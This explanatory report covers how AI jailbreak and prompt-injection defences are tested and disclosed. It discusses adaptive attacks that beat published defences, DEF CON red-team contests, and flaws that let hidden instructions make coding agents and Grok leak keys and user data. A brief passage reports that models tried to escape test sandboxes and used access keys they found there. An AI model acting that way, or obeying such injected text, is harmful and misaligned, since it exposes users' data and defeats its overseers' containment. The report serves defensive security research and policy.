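Machine-learning researchers had years of warning about this from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how one team got past ten published methods for detecting such inputs, a second defeated seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and a third broke all thirteen that it examined from 2018 to 2020. Training a model on fresh attacks, generated against it as it learns, has held up better. But this reduces accuracy on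 ordinary inputs and does not protect against other types of attack.

### Twelve defences under a harder test

Defences for language models have proved just as fragile. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most were first reported to have attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive testing, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper was on the programme of USENIX Security in 2026.

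The 12 defences covered four approaches: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering suspicious text, and running a check that relies on information hidden from the attacker. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attacker it thought most likely to succeed. The attacker could learn from each failure and had plenty of computing power. The team checked apparent successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes earned high scores without achieving anything.

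Eight of the defences faced attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether prompt injections can misdirect an AI agent. AgentDojo comes with a standard attack that never changes. These are some of the success rates for that attack and for an automated attacker that adapted:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
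| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have scored perfectly even if it did nothing. The adaptive attacker succeeded three times in four against the unprotected model and about half the time against the model protected by Spotlighting or PIGuard, so both defences probably helped. Results varied a lot between runs, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

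Some defences also let models complete far fewer ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard. A filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work will also block some attacks, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show how much legitimate work was lost.

The study tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defence, not how often ordinary criminals would. In the tests of filters, the attacker could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt, which a stranger sending emails usually could not. But the attacks did not take many tries. When the automated attacker succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed attacks, so they somewhat understate the effort.

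The team also did not test designs in which an agent settles its plan before reading any outside material, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. Still, because these designs exist, the study does not show that all defences are hopeless. The designs also give some support to Bargury's advice to set hard limits on what an agent can do.

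Fixed tests are still useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and most of the prompt injections researchers had found on live websites by early 2026 were crude. A score against known attacks may be a fair guide to how well a product will withstand people who copy them. It is misleading if a vendor presents it as the success rate for all attackers.

### People and automated attackers

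Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 29 scenarios, the participants and the automated attacker faced the same defence and model. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

That comparison is between a crowd and a single automated run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than it. Much of the crowd's advantage therefore probably came from having many people with different ideas. The researchers expected the automated attacker to improve if it could also make several independent attempts.

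Most individual submissions failed. In the contest's MELON challenge, at most 2.4% succeeded, whichever model the defence protected. Reporting only the average success rate would have made MELON look strong, even though someone eventually got past the defence.

People may not keep their lead for long. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed new test methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the new methods need access to a model's inner workings.

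If AI could do this work reliably, it could act as an expert opponent and test every new defence before publication. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close AI was to doing so. In this benchmark, an AI agent tries to break published defences against adversarial examples in images, as security researchers do in their own work. The benchmark includes 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course, and 51 in the original research code.

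To collect the real code, Carlini and colleagues narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 suitable ones that linked to code, but they could get the defences from only 46 to run. Most of the others still did not run after several hours of work, often because they depended on outdated software.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version lacked. In the final version, from July, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

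The exercises were also a poor way to compare models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Opus 4 broke similar shares of them, 75% and 79%. On real code, Opus 4 broke 30%, more than twice as many as the older model. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show what AI can do in late 2026, but they do show that a benchmark made of tidy exercises can hide a large difference in practical skill.

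### When the best models pass every test

By 2026, many public tests of AI hacking skill had the opposite problem of being too easy for the best models. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If one model solves 39 of 40 tasks and another solves all 40, the difference may be luck, and neither score shows how much harder a task each model could solve. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini was uninformative for the same reason, since a defence can't score better than zero.

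In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that by late 2025 the company considered public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin's agents had passed all of them within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells its own AI testing, so it benefits if customers distrust the free alternatives. "Useless" goes too far, because a high score still proves that a model has at least the skills the test requires. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index also warned that tests meant to last for years were becoming saturated within months.

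Most of the older tests set short, separate tasks, typically a staged puzzle with a known solution or a flaw that developers had already fixed, so they soon became too easy for models that can plan and act for hours. A real break-in takes many steps, and the attacker must recover from mistakes and avoid detection. Slater wanted new tests to measure longer attacks and how much effort and money they take.

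Several replacements appeared in the summer of 2026. Irregular, which tests models for AI companies and governments, released a benchmark of tasks such as gaining greater control of a system and reaching a restricted network. Anthropic announced it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that would rate a jailbreak by its consequences as well as by whether it worked. US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

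More realistic tests are also riskier, because the closer a test environment is to a real company's network, the more damage a model that escapes could do. Slater said models were getting better at trying to escape from the isolated computers used for testing, and had used access keys they found there.

Benchmarks of resistance to attack have changed too, most simply by adding new attacks more often. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an automated way to turn published jailbreak research into tests that anyone can run on many models. The strongest of the recreated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. Updating the tests this way should reveal weaknesses that an old set of attacks would miss, but developers of a defence can still read the papers the attacks come from.

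A second approach builds the adaptive attacker into the benchmark. *Adaptive Adversaries* gives AI attackers five rounds to adjust their approach. Between 8.3% and 19.0% of attacks then succeed, depending on the model under attack. Three different attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A test with a single automated attacker may therefore miss much of what a varied group would find, as in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

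The average also hid where each model was weak. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario attackers succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. There were few attempts, so the 95% intervals are wide (36–80% and 1–30%), but they don't overlap. The overall ranking would badly mislead a company whose product resembled that scenario.

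A third approach is to estimate the attacker's cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much someone would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the testers ran, and FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000.

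An attack's cost is closer to what defenders need to know than its success rate, and a scale in dollars has no maximum score that every model can reach. But the $14,000 figure reflects only the failure of FAR.AI's methods, and a cleverer attacker might spend less.

### Two thousand people and eight chatbots

Contests are another way to test AI against opponents who adapt. In August 2023, three organisations, including DEF CON's AI Village, invited visitors to attack eight language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

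Participants could choose from 21 tasks. Some concerned security, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others concerned accuracy or prejudice, such as getting it to invent a law or make a false claim about a group of people. KQED reported that tasks were worth 20 to 50 points. Getting a false claim about political history, for example, earned 20, and getting bias against a particular group earned 50. Judges decided whether each submission counted, and the three top scorers each won a $4,500 graphics processor. The winner scored 510 points from 21 accepted submissions.

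Participants held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them as successes. The judges accepted 2,702, or 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%) and about 15% of all conversations. Neither figure is a normal attack success rate, because participants submitted only conversations they thought had worked and chose tasks that interested them. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while a task about inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191.

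The results could not show which company's model was safest, because the organisers concealed the models' names and the models had very different safeguards. According to the event's final report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others added further layers of protection. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, Sven Cattell, the AI Village's founder, said that getting the companies to take part had been hard and that the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like".

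Judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure. One task was to make a model generate a claim that some people are less valuable than others. One participant got the output that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was only a remark about the job's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it ranked people, because not everyone has the same chance of becoming a doctor.

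The event produced a large collection of conversations for researchers to study. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and the final report warned that users might accidentally steer a model towards a false answer. A benchmark of obviously hostile prompts would be unlikely to reveal that risk.

### Asking hackers for statistics

The organisers of the second event, in August 2024, tried to fix several of these problems. The only target was OLMo, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a separate model that screened out harmful requests and answers. The organisers published a model card, a document stating what the system should and should not do, and defined a flaw as behaviour that violated the card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and prepared 200 flaw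 reports.

A panel from the institute and its partners judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, whereas the year before, one bad answer could have been enough. The most common reason for rejection was that a report gave only a single example of a known kind of failure, as a typical demonstration does.

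Many hackers found this frustrating. On the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples and kept $500 awards for evidence of a general weakness. Participants then submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer, annoyed at first by both rules, learned to gather stronger evidence and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues report that the panel paid $7,400 of a possible $10,000, while DEF CON reports $7,850, shared among 48 people.

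The software recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant could not show the panel only the failures. Such selective reporting is one of the main complaints about conference talks. The attacks also revealed that the organisers had connected the screening model more permissively than they intended. Testing either model alone would probably not have exposed this mistake.

It is less clear that the reports made the system safer during the event. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and its model card could be read as approving that use. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. That warned careful users, but the model would still have given the same advice to anyone who asked.

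Results also depend on how skilled the attackers are. Sander Schulhoff, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, warned newcomers in *What to Expect at Your First AI Red-Teaming Event* that most people at such events are "complete beginners". A system that survives two days of their attacks may still fail quickly against an expert.

### What is the model supposed to do?

Cattell, who had helped run both events, concluded that the approach itself was faulty. DEF CON published the argument in February 2025 in its first *Hackers' Almanack*, an annual report for policymakers, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell wrote that publicly red teaming an AI model "is not possible" because there is no adequate documentation of what these models are for. Red teams look for unknown problems, which benchmarks of known problems don't cover. But when a red team finds something surprising,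 nobody can tell whether it is a flaw unless the developer has stated how the model should behave.

The *Almanack* also argued that one-off events cannot cover everything people might type into a general-purpose model. It said that a "collection of great hacks" had not made AI systems secure, and that governments were wrong to rely on developers red teaming their models before release.

Cattell proposed a permanent system modelled on how software companies handle vulnerability reports. Developers would first publish model cards that state a model's intended uses and restrictions in enough detail for outsiders to test. They would accept reports from the public at any time. Each report would need statistical proof that a safeguard was too easy to break in a situation the card covers. The public could also challenge the developer's benchmarks. AI Village tried that last idea in 2025 with *Generative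 Red Team 3*, which offered bounties for showing that a model's evaluations were incomplete or wrong.

The criticism is convincing for disputes like the one about doctors, where the answer depends on what the developer meant the model to do. It is much weaker for many security flaws. In Zenity's demonstration, ChatGPT sent a user's secret keys to an attacker, and anyone could tell that this was a failure without reading a model card. "Not possible" is therefore an exaggeration, at least where an attack harms a user who never agreed to it.

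The remedy also lets developers avoid criticism, because a company that writes its own model card can exclude any use that turns out badly, as the OLMo panel did with legal advice. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could instead list the uses they have shown to be safe and treat all others as unsupported. That would make the claims easier to test, but most companies advertise their models as good for almost anything and might resist a short list.

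Running such a system would take a lot of skilled work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review, and some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. A company with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more reports, though it could also afford far more reviewers.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Organisers of contests on ordinary software can plant flaws themselves, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as a flaw. DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which gave teams two years to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven finalists, chosen from 90 teams, competed for the main prizes, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON in August 2025.

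*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper about the winning system, reports that the final had three unscored practice rounds and one scored round. For the scored round, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code from real projects. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, says teams earned points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and repairing them correctly, with rewards for speed and accuracy. Once a system was running, its builders could not intervene. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers checked the repairs by hand afterwards.

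Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per repair, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from universities and Samsung, won $4 million, Trail of Bits won $3 million and the company Theori won $1.5 million.

DARPA's written account gives higher rates, with 86% of the planted flaws found and 68% repaired, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. These rates match 54 and 43 out of 63, so DARPA may have left seven planted flaws out of its calculation. Performance improved greatly by either count, but the final used different projects and flaws, so the gain cannot be credited entirely to better systems.

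The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, which makes the contest a demonstration as well as a benchmark. Six of these flaws were in C and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. The overall repair rate for planted flaws did not indicate such a difference. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

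Nobody knows how many other real flaws the systems missed, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 18 they found. It can be calculated for the planted flaws, but those may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes programmers make by accident, so it helps to have both kinds in one contest.

DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The contest's $359,000 bill for computing and AI models excludes two years of development and the prize money. The comparison is fairer for someone who uses the finished systems, which the finalists had to release as open source.

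A team's rank also depended on more than its skill at finding flaws, because a crash that nobody could repair might end its run. *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest, therefore examined more than the scores to find out what had driven performance.

### How much a contest can combine

| Contest | What participants attacked | What earned points or money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Eight unnamed language models | Completing any of 21 tasks | 2,702 accepted submissions |
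| DEF CON, 2024 | OLMo and its screening model | Evidence that the model card was wrong | 200 reports, at least $7,400 paid |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Real software with 70 planted flaws | Finding, proving and repairing flaws | 54 planted and 18 real flaws found |

The 2023 event had adaptive attackers, as demonstrations do, but its score was not a useful measurement. The 2024 event came much closer to combining the two kinds of evidence, because people chose their own attacks on a working system and the organisers had a record of the failures as well as the successes. But it covered only one system, so it could not compare systems.

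The AI Cyber Challenge had the clearest scoring and the most realistic targets, but it did not test a defence against an adaptive attacker. The planted flaws did not change, and no opponent reacted to the teams' repairs. The results are good evidence of how well AI could find and fix flaws in 2025, but they provide little evidence of how long a repaired system would withstand someone determined to break in again.

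Nasr and colleagues' online contest was probably the best combination of the two. It used fixed scenarios and recorded attempts, but let hundreds of people adapt their attacks, and human judges heard appeals when the automatic grader seemed wrong. It also ran each scenario with and without a defence, and didn't tell participants that a defence might be there. But the success rates with and without a defence are hard to compare. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with one of the filters and only 9% without it, most likely because people tried harder or learned more on one version than on the other.

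Vendors could reduce this problem by randomly assigning participants to the old or new version of a product and giving everyone the same number of attempts. That would show whether the update made attacks harder for comparable participants. It would not show what a criminal could do with more time, more money or a better idea, so vendors would still need a way for outsiders to report attacks after the contest ends.

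## What makes vendors fix a flaw

An outsider who reports a working attack gives the vendor a specific flaw to fix. The report identifies the product and shows what goes wrong, and under coordinated disclosure it usually comes with a planned publication date. An engineer can reproduce the attack, change the product and try the attack again. A benchmark score comes with no specific flaw to fix and no deadline. It measures what share of a set of attacks succeeded, and often appears next to competitors' scores.

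Vendors can ignore a benchmark score because nobody is waiting for a reply. When they do respond, they do so mainly through later training and in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model. Training can weaken many attacks at once, which a patch for a single flaw rarely does. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but people still using the older model did not benefit.

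A vendor can also disclose a weakness in a system card without fixing it. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a VentureBeat story, compares three companies' cards after a researcher attacked several coding agents (AI systems that write software and run commands). Anthropic had already warned in its card that its Claude Code Security Review tool was "not hardened against prompt injection", but only the demonstration showed what an attacker could steal. In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported results for prompt injections against the model but not against the agent and its tools.

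### Three coding agents at Black Hat

In 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own software project with the default settings, so no vendor could blame a careless customer. All three attacks could steal secret keys. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Novee disclosed the flaws in late July and that the vendors had patched them all by the time Meged demonstrated them at Black Hat in August.

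Anthropic needed three patches over about three months, because Meged found another way in after each one. According to an attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Anthropic first responded to the second report by saying that the problem was outside its threat model and that the control Meged had bypassed was never meant as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then demonstrated one, and Anthropic closed it.

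Novee reported the third Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-54316, through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Anthropic patched it on 17 June, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). The catalogue entry followed on 23 June, according to *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Google published an advisory about Gemini CLI on 24 April with the maximum severity score of 10.0 (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). It redesigned how the agent decides what to trust instead of only patching the flaw. The flaw had no published CVE until 24 June (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-12537*, 2026), so an organisation that tracks flaws only by CVE number could have missed it for two months. OpenAI split its vulnerable process into separate jobs, so that the part reading strangers' text no longer shared a workspace with the more powerful part.

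Real attacks don't seem to have prompted Google's repair in April. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the official record of the flaw, shows that CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 24 June, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

The severity scores were a poor guide to urgency. The Claude Code flaw scored 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1 of the common scoring standard but 6.0 (medium) under version 4.0. The Gemini CLI flaw's CVE entry lists a lower score under version 3.1 (7.8) than under version 4.0 (10.0). An organisation that fixes everything scoring 7 or more would have treated the Claude Code flaw as urgent under version 3.1 but not under version 4.0.

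Other reports about coding agents had mixed results. On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) described a separate Claude Code flaw that Anthropic had fixed a month earlier (VPNCentral, *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*, 2026). The researcher Aonan Guan received bounties from Anthropic, Google and GitHub for an attack on their agents, but none of the three assigned a CVE or published an advisory (VibecodedThis, *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*). The bounties confirmed the flaw to Guan but didn't warn customers running old versions.

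Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. According to the company blog Hyrax (2026), several of them received reports of another type of weakness and responded differently. Amazon's cloud division promptly patched its product and assigned a CVE, GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity to "low", OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable", and Google acknowledged the problem without giving a timeline. Vendors disagree partly because coding agents are supposed to run commands and change files. An action that is normal in a project the user trusts can be a serious problem in one the user doesn't, according to research covered by IT Brief Australia.

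These disagreements continued after the Black Hat talk. A month later, Manifold Security published eight more flaws in seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Four were still unfixed, according to *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행* (송, 2026).

### The Grok leak

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, also received a detailed private report in 2026, but apparently did not fix the flaw that summer. The security company Adversa AI had found that a user who asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page could lose private data to the page's author. The data included the user's name, rough location and everything they had typed in that conversation.

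Adversa AI reported a data-theft flaw in Grok to xAI on 3 June, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty (*Zero-click Grok data theft*, 2026). xAI acknowledged the report but did not explain what it would do or when. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report. Adversa published its findings the next day, leaving out the working attack text.

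The company that found the flaw supplied this timeline, and it sells a product that it says can stop such attacks on coding agents. Salesforce corrected Zenity's account the year before, which is a reason for caution. But SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in 2026, had a chance to dispute the dates and did not respond to The Register, according to *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data when it was published.

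xAI had also responded poorly to earlier reports. In 2024 the security blog Embrace The Red published several flaws in Grok, including ways to leak data. Its author had answered xAI's questions for weeks before the company closed every report as "Informational", according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a jailbreak could make its model explain how to build a chemical weapon. The only response was automated, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

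Adversa used a related technique to make Gemini produce forbidden content, but never told Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The technique's success rate against Gemini still fell sharply between June and August. Adversa could not tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or both. Google may have learned of the weakness from other people or its own tests, so a vendor can improve a product without a report from the person who found the flaw.

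### Why a patch rarely ends the problem

An ordinary software flaw is often a missing check, and adding the check removes the flaw. Prompt injection has no equivalent repair. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security explained why at a London conference in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved web page as one sequence of text, and it has no reliable way to identify which instructions are authorized. A vendor can train a model to ignore one attack or build a filter that catches it, but another attacker can present the same instructions differently.

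The repairs to the coding agents mostly changed the software around the model. Anthropic's patches removed some actions that a misled agent could take, and OpenAI's separation of the two jobs limited what one misled agent could pass to the next. The models remained just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. This is why all three vendors could truthfully say they had closed their flaws while prompt injection remained unsolved, and why Meged could keep finding new routes of attack.

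Security advice increasingly assumes that some injections will succeed. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* recommends controlling who can supply text to an agent and limiting the damage if an attacker gets through. OpenAI advises companies to ensure that access controls keep working even "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Fogel cited a rule from Meta that an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to communicate with the outside world. The rule reduces the damage but doesn't guarantee safety, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three.

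Jailbreaks are harder to contain this way. When the answer itself is harmful, taking away the model's tools doesn't help, so the vendor has to rely on training and filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these can be effective, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, one report can help a vendor block many prompts besides the one it contains. But most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had also done well against known attacks before an adaptive attacker beat them. Blocking a whole class still forces attackers to find a new one, which may take considerable time, but the vendor can't promise that they will fail.

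### What bug bounties pay for

Ordinary patching suits AI flaws so poorly that vendors have had to decide which ones their bug bounties should cover. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers AI risks that do not qualify as ordinary security vulnerabilities. According to its programme page, it accepts prompt injections that can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the attack must work at least half the time.

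This threshold keeps OpenAI from spending time on flukes, and it requires finders to measure a success rate, which conference speakers often leave out. But it excludes some attacks that would worry a customer. If an attack works on 20% of independent attempts, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them.

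Google's AI bug bounty programme pays for prompt injections that affect a user's account or data, but not for getting a model to produce forbidden text. The examples in *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* include hidden instructions that make Google Home unlock a door or send summaries of a user's email to an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope, which is too broad a summary.

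| Company | What outsiders can report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents and other AI abuse risks; weapons-related jailbreaks in a separate programme | Hijacks must work at least half the time; the weapons programme requires acceptance and confidentiality |
| Google | Prompt injections that steal data or take harmful actions | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful content |
| Anthropic | Weapons-related jailbreaks, plus hacking-related ones for Fable 5 | The weapons programme requires acceptance and confidentiality |
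| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws | Sends "model issues" to an email address |

The terms for the weapons programmes and for SpaceXAI come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay of 3 August 2026, which also lists Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. "Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy and self-assessment

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, that those that have one often demand silence, and that each company grades the severity of its own failures. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which compiled the leaderboard of jailbreak costs and tests models for developers including OpenAI. He and Barton-Cooper both find jailbreaks themselves, so they know the process well but would also benefit from better-paid and more open reporting.

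The confidentiality terms are strict. Under OpenAI's weapons programme, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic's programme bars participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without consent. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, but the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to warn those companies. Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings.

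Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is reasonable, because a method for getting weapons instructions could help a terrorist before the vendor blocks it. But they object that the secrecy has no end date. Coordinated disclosure traditionally gave a vendor a few months, after which the finder could publish. This is harder to do with a jailbreak, because the vendor may never be able to say that the weakness is gone. An embargo that lasts until a complete fix may therefore never end, while the method may still work if the embargo ends on a set date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

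Their complaint about severity has less direct evidence behind it. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an obvious reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. The essay doesn't count how many reports companies graded too low, and outsiders could hardly do so while the grading rules and most reports remain secret.

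Google defends its exclusion by arguing that a bounty is the wrong tool for such problems, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its AI programme, make a similar distinction between security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and need protection against large-scale misuse.

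DEF CON's 2024 event gives Google's argument some support, because the judges received so many individual jailbreaks that they soon stopped paying for them. A company with Google's audience could spend a fortune on slight variations of the same trick. But Google could decline to pay for each jailbreak and still provide a good way to report serious ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried its feedback buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but not describe a method, and that they couldn't find out whether anyone had acted on the complaint. In August, Adversa cited the exclusion as the reason for not telling Google about its technique.

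### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to start by publishing their grading rules, letting independent experts hear appeals and accepting reports all year. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC's work with software companies.

The clearinghouse would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited time to respond. The clearinghouse would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the companies had contributed, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long repairs took.

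The strongest reason for a clearinghouse is that jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. A vendor has little incentive to warn its competitors, and a finder bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn them. But the clearinghouse would also hold the most dangerous working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. And because the companies would fund the bounties, the clearinghouse would need some protection against pressure to grade leniently.

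A first version of the reporting part already exists. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a group of academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI in July 2026, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. It is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose not to take part. If Adversa had reported the Grok leak this way, the public would at least have had an independent record of when xAI received the warning, though CERT/CC still could not have made xAI fix anything.

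### Does publicity speed up repairs?

The flaws that Meged and Microsoft reported were fixed before they were publicized. Google issued its advisory more than three months before Meged's talk, and Anthropic fixed its flaw a month before Microsoft described it. The vendors may have hurried because they expected the researchers to publish. But researchers who follow coordinated disclosure usually wait for the fix before publishing, so the fix tends to come first whether or not the vendor hurried.

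The prospect of publicity had no visible effect in Grok's case over 77 days. Actual publicity can also fail to get flaws fixed. Zenity found that attacks it had shown against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 still worked a year later.

What the finder demonstrates may matter more than how many people hear about it. In a private exchange, Anthropic dismissed Meged's second report until Meged showed how an attacker could use the weakness to steal secrets. The vendors' interests probably mattered too, because Meged's attacks put their own keys and software projects at risk, whereas the Grok leak exposed customers' conversations. A company has good reason to fix the first kind of problem even if nobody hears about it.

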